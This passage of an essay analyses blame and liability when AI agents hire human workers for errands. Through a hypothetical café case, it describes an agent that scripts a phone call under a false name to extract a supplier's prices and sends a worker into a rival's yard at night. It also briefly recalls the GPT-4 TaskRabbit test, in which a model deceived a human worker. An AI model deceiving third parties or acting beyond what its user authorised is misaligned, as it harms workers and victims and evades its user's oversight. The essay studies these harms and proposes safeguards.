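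*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, is closer to B's situation. Participants read advice written by a person or a language model before they reported a result that affected their pay. Advice that encouraged lying made them less honest whether a person or a model had written it, and telling them that it came from an AI made no difference. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. If this also applies to paid errands, a label saying "posted by an AI agent" wouldn't have made B much less likely to follow the script.

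Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related problem from aviation called the "authority gradient". When the difference in rank or experience is too large, junior people may not speak up about an instruction that worries them. An AI agent doesn't formally outrank a worker, but it writes confidently, seems to know the whole plan and decides whether the worker gets paid.

### What a worker should know

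People are complicit in someone else's wrong when they contribute to it in a way that makes them share the blame. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz bases this on the intention to take part in a joint project. Someone who joins a huge bombing raid on a city is complicit even if their plane makes no difference to the outcome. On this view, A was not complicit in a plan to spy on the rival, because A meant only to take some photographs. B didn't know the plan either, but B meant to deceive the supplier, which was wrong in itself unless the supplier had agreed to it.

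Ignorance is usually an excuse, unless the person is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* considers people such as a well-meaning doctor who doesn't keep up with medical research and then harms a patient with an outdated treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor is to blame for the injury or only for failing to keep up. Criminal law usually requires more than blameworthy ignorance for guilt, so a worker can deserve some blame for not asking questions without being guilty of a crime.

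An errand worker is in a weaker position than the doctor, who could have read the research. The worker can ask in one message what the job is for, but can't check the answer. So it seems fair to expect workers to ask when something is odd, but not to investigate. The possible harm also matters. Someone asked to note when a named person leaves home should refuse unless given a convincing reason, while someone asked for a shop's opening hours needn't worry.

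Need also reduces a worker's blame. JURIST's commentary describes these marketplaces as a potential opportunity for people with few other ways to earn foreign income. A worker who needs $40 for food has a better excuse for a small lie than someone who wants extra spending money. But need is a weak excuse for serious harm, and it doesn't reduce the victim's loss. The worker's need can also make the hirer more blameworthy, particularly if the hirer relies on finding people too poor to refuse.

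### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after the plane's speed sensors iced up, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the public blame fell on them, although automation had helped create the situation.

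An article on AIhub (2026) similarly argues that calling AI agents autonomous hides the human work they depend on and exposes the people who do it to liability. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) also warns that the nearest human operator may be the wrong person to hold liable. Workers hired by an agent have even less control than Elish's pilots, who are at least supposed to supervise the autopilot. A worker on a $25 errand may not know that software is involved.

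Still, not everyone who gets caught is a scapegoat. A pilot in an unfamiliar emergency has seconds to react, but B had time to read the script and decline the job. B is in a moral crumple zone only insofar as people blame B for things B couldn't have known or changed, such as the agent's decision to target the supplier.

### Blame in the café case

B deserves the most blame for the lie, because B knew the name was false and went ahead anyway. If B asked whether the supplier had agreed and the agent said yes, B deserves much less blame. Either way, B isn't to blame for the whole scheme. The law may still place most of the blame on B, because B was the only human who knowingly said something false.

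A deserves very little blame. A committed a minor wrong against the rival by entering the yard at night without asking, and was careless about their own safety, but A was also the one who got hurt. A court may reduce A's damages for that carelessness. This can be a sensible way to divide the cost of the injury, but it doesn't mean that A wronged the café owner by falling.

How much blame the café owner deserves depends on what the owner knew. An owner who gave the agent a card and a login to a hiring site, and then didn't check what it did, took a careless risk with other people's safety. An owner who reasonably believed that the agent could only search the web did nothing wrong. Even then, on Kiener's view, the owner should explain to A and the supplier what happened, because the owner's project harmed them. The law may require less than this for the supplier but more for A, since the owner's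 insurer might have to pay for A's treatment even if the owner was blameless.

Legal and moral responsibility differ most for the developer, which probably owes the supplier no money. But if its tests showed the agent inventing false names and it released the product without an approval step, it may deserve more blame than the owner, who had never seen those tests. Similarly, Section 230 immunity doesn't morally excuse a marketplace that could have paid someone a few dollars to read the post and chose not to.

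It can happen that nobody deserves blame for a harm, but only if several people were careful. Suppose the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, the owner had set sensible limits, and B had asked about the call and received a convincing lie. The supplier would still have lost its confidential prices, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the call. But the owner could delete the list, tell the supplier what had happened and stop the agent from doing it again. An owner who kept the list and used it would deserve blame for that decision, even if the original goal was innocent.

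## How could a responsible human be kept identifiable?

The café owner can apologise to the supplier or pay for worker A's treatment only if somebody can connect the owner to the errands. On RentAHuman the worker may see only an account name, and the supplier saw even less. Some proposals would keep a person or company linked to whatever an agent orders. Others would stop the harmful order or ensure there is money for the victim.

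### Telling workers that the customer is an AI

The easiest measure is a notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this since August 2, 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, so the café owner would not have to do anything. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the official guidelines cover AI agents that interact with people directly. An agent that messages an applicant seems to meet that condition. A job post that the agent writes and a marketplace displays is a less certain case.

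The law firm Covington explains that people must get the notice by the first interaction at the latest. The notice isn't required when it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI. A developer who argued that this is always obvious on a site called RentAHuman would have a poor case, because humans write most of the posts there and the site's own labels are unreliable.

American state laws do less for workers. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or an election. A job offer might count, since the worker is selling a service, but the ban applies only if the person using the bot intends to deceive. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks, and Maine requires a notice when a reasonable consumer could mistake a chatbot for a human. Both of these laws protect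 consumers, and workers usually aren't consumers.

None of these laws requires the agent to reveal whom it acts for, which is what an injured worker most needs to know. In the GPT-4 test, even if the model had truthfully said it was a robot, the TaskRabbit worker would not have known that the Alignment Research Center was involved. A rule could also require the agent to give the customer's name. That would be a very small burden for a business, but a private person may have good reasons not to give their name to every stranger who applies to collect a parcel.

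### Identifiers for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, in which somebody checks who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate, which lets the police find the driver without telling everyone on the road who that is. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's or company's name and release it when someone needs it for a legal claim.

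*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a unique identifier for each "instance" of a system, roughly one chat session, together with information such as past incidents. If an agent creates further agents, their identifiers link back to the original. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent sets up several others to make scam calls. The telephone company records each identifier, and the police follow the links back to the user. The same method could connect a stalker's errands even if a different agent had posted each one.

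In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues name crowdwork platforms, which give small jobs to many people, as one place where identifiers might be worth requiring. A marketplace would then refuse a post from an agent without one. But the basic identifier they suggest doesn't include the user's name, so it leads to a responsible human only if the company running the agent knows who its customer is. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can avoid using such a company. People can also lend or steal identifiers, and a stolen one could get an innocent user accused.

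The main drawback of keeping a responsible human identifiable is the loss of privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, accepts that liability may be the best reason to identify agents, but warns that their activity can reveal much more than web browsing does. For example, a user might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can link the same identifier, they can piece together such details. RentAHuman has already exposed its users' data, so a marketplace may not be a safe place to keep the names of responsible humans.

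A badge can also mislead people. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman's "certified" badge on several of the problematic posts, and one account there posted under three different names. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because sites with something to hide had more reason to seek certification.

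An agent often logs in as its user, so the website can't distinguish the two. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends digital credentials that name both the user and the agent. Adoption has started with companies' own software and with payments. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments on similar ideas in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). However, NIST's proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers agents inside an organisation and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent on a hiring site, for later.

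Payment companies may be the first to keep a responsible human identifiable. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user's permission is a signed message tied to the contents of one transaction. It also describes similar systems from Visa and from OpenAI and Stripe. If hiring sites accepted only such payments, every hire would be linked to a user's signed permission. But the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026) that it remained unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction.

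### Records of who ordered what

Once an identifier has led to a person, a log shows what that person did. When an agent hires a worker, a useful log would contain the user's goal, the agent's instruction, the messages with the worker, and any approval. Such a log would settle most arguments about what the café owner knew.

Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. In a chain of agents, each would check the work of the next and pass a signed report back up. Booth and colleagues ask how to stop anyone from altering such records and how to connect each action to a human's authorisation.

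If the owner never saw an instruction, no technical method can record their approval, and the log will show only that the agent wrote it. Workers may also have trouble getting the records, because the agent's goal and working notes are usually held by the user or the developer, who may be the people a worker wants to sue. The AI Act's postponed duty to keep logs will cover only some employers. A marketplace could keep its own copy of the instructions and messages. Storing them would cost almost nothing, but the marketplace would then have a lot of private correspondence to protect.

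### What workers could demand

A marketplace could require every post to state how the result will be used. This would help most with errands that look harmless individually. Businesses might object that it reveals their plans to competitors, and an agent could invent a purpose. But even an invented purpose, if written down, is useful to a worker who later has to show that they believed it. RentAHuman apparently doesn't require a stated purpose, since the listing through which someone was paid to walk in circles in Porto gave no reason.

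Mehta and Deshkumar also want the site to show whether a post came through the website or from software, and to correct its "human" labels. The server already has that information, so this change would be easy.

A contractor can always turn down a job, but refusing is harder after accepting it. A worker who arrives at a dark yard has to either go in or lose $25 and perhaps get a bad review. EU law protects employees who leave their work because of serious and imminent danger, but it generally doesn't cover contractors. Tomašev and colleagues propose two-way contracts that compensate whoever does the work if the customer cancels, and allow renegotiation when circumstances change. These contracts could naturally be extended to pay part of the fee to a worker who refuses on safety grounds. Some people would abuse this, so the marketplace would probably have to ask for a photograph or limit how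 often anyone could claim.

The escrow lock that Mehta and Deshkumar propose would partly protect people who do the work while applying. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever takes a task should first deposit their own money as a guarantee. That may make sense between companies' agents, but it is less attractive for human workers. Someone who needs $25 may not have money for a deposit, and a dishonest customer could try to keep the deposit by reporting that the work had failed.

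### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "liability firebreak" for an agreed point in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, without passing any of it on, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The aim is to prevent responsibility from fading as one agent instructs another.

The first option works only if the developer or an insurer has agreed to pay, because an AI agent can't owe a debt. The second option amounts to the approval step that OpenTrain already uses for hires. The paper also recommends explicit confirmation before an agent does anything irreversible or high-consequence.

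People stop reading confirmations when there are too many, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for them only when a task is risky or uncertain. They also suggest that short, unimportant tasks could skip the whole procedure, because the checks might cost more than the task is worth. Judged by price, a $25 errand would seem to qualify, even if a stranger could get hurt. They also ask regulators to make safety checks mandatory for certain kinds of task, such as those involving payments or health data. Sending a person to a physical place could reasonably be added to that list.

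Researchers at Google DeepMind designed the framework, which others could build. There is little sign that hiring sites have adopted any of it beyond the ordinary approval button.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A human assistant who commits fraud for an employer can go to prison, which is a reason to refuse. An AI agent has no such reason unless someone builds it in. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose "law-following AI", agents that developers design to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the user. Their argument relies on agency law, which assumes that human agents are held responsible for their own crimes, so that an employer can't profit by having someone else commit them.

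The proposal is persuasive for clear cases, such as an order to buy stolen goods, but harder to apply when legality depends on someone's state of mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to software. B's call, for example, might be legitimate if the supplier had agreed to it. An agent that refused every call under a false name would turn away honest customers, while one that accepted any explanation would be easy to fool. The paper also warns that existing laws may not cover actions that are harmless when a human takes them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale.

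Making AI agents follow the law also doesn't identify a responsible human. It reduces the number of harmful orders, but anyone harmed by an order that gets through still has to find someone to sue.

Developers have adopted a looser version in their rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy treats hiring as a high-risk use and requires human review and disclosure when the product deals with consumers. Both rules apply more clearly to a shop recruiting staff than to a single errand, which may not count as employment or as high-stakes.

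In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its description of desired model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within firm limits and subject to human oversight. None of the five values is specific to hiring, so much depends on the model's judgement. Honesty and harm minimisation should both count against writing a false name into B's script, even though the owner gave no instructions about it. Relying on judgement is useful because nobody can list every bad errand in advance, but A and B have no contract with OpenAI, so they probably couldn't enforce any of the spec.

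### Strict liability and insurance

Krook wants users to face strict criminal liability for known risks. A milder rule would make them pay compensation, without convicting them, whenever a job their agent commissions injures someone. A careful user would sometimes have to pay for an accident they could not have prevented. But employers bear the same risk for their staff, and the user, unlike the victim, chose to use the agent.

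In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for those who operate high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a maximum of €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission preferred a fault-based directive, which it has since withdrawn. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 shows how the insurance could work. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or the owner was to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

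The insurance premium for a paid errand could vary with the danger. In the negligence example, the expected loss from a night-time errand on someone else's property was $20, so a fair premium would nearly double the cost of a $25 job. A customer who had to pay that much extra might wait until morning. For a daytime parcel collection with a hundredth of the risk, the premium would be 20 cents. These figures are invented, and insurers don't yet have much data to replace them.

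Insurance can also solve part of the privacy problem. An insurer would check who the user is before selling a policy, so a marketplace could ask for a valid policy number without learning the user's name. Chan and colleagues mention insurers among the parties that could assume responsibility for an agent's actions. No country seems to require such insurance yet. Insurance would do little for victims of deliberate fraud, because liability policies commonly exclude intentional wrongs and many don't cover purely financial loss.

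### Making the agent a legal person

The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself legally liable. A legislature could give AI agents a legal status like a company's and require each one to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance. A worker could then sue the agent named in the job post and collect from that money or insurance, without finding the user or proving that anyone was careless. This would help most when the user is anonymous or abroad, or when several companies blame one another.

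The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that new legal personality was unnecessary.

The chief objection is that the agent would shield the people behind it. Suppose a user puts $500 into a new agent, the agent causes a $10,000 injury, and the law holds only the agent responsible. The victim gets at most $500, and the user starts again with another agent. Pope Leo XIV raised the moral side of this objection when he spoke to AI scientists on October 30, 2026. He said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to the Catholic World News report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also wanted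 decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight.

Supporters of personhood can reply that the law could require a larger fund and keep the user and developer liable too. That answers the objection about shielding, but it also removes most of the reason for personhood, because compulsory insurance could provide the same fund without a new kind of legal person. A user who wants limited liability can already set up a company and run the agent through it, though courts sometimes hold the owners liable if a company exists only to avoid debts. The case for personhood might be stronger if agents came to operate without owners, but lawmakers could also prohibit that.

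### Which proposals would have helped A, B and the supplier?

The table assumes that each measure works as intended and that the other facts of the café case stay the same.

| Proposal | Worker A | Worker B | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the customer is an AI | Little change | Little change | None |
| Agent identifier linked to a verified user | Can find the owner | Can show who hired them | Can find the owner, through B or the marketplace |
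| Log of instructions and approvals | Evidence for a claim | Evidence of what B knew | Evidence for a claim |
| Stated purpose and paid right to refuse | Might have left uninjured | Might have declined | Might have kept its prices |
| Owner's approval before each hire | Probably no errand at night | Probably no call | Probably no loss |
| Agent that refuses illegal orders | Uncertain | Probably no call | Probably no loss |
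| Strict liability with insurance | Treatment paid for | None | Probably none |
| Agent as a funded legal person | Paid, if the fund is large enough | Someone else to blame | Perhaps paid |

Requiring the owner to approve each hire in advance would have made the biggest difference. A request to pay a stranger $40 to ring the supplier under a false name is hard to misread, and an owner who only wanted to understand a rival's success would probably have refused. But the agent would have to show the owner the actual instruction. If the screen had shown only "market research, $40", approval would have been little evidence that the owner knew what the worker was being hired to do.

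It is less certain that a law-following agent would have protected A. Walking into a yard to take photographs may be a civil wrong without being a crime, and the agent may not have known whether the yard was open to visitors. Insurance is more dependable for A because it pays even if every precaution fails.

The supplier is the hardest to help afterwards. A notice or a contract protects people who use the marketplace, but the supplier didn't know a marketplace was involved. If B refused to talk, the supplier would have only a phone number and a false name, and would probably need a court order to learn who had made the call. An identifier would then help only if the marketplace had recorded it with B's job and still had the record when the supplier asked.
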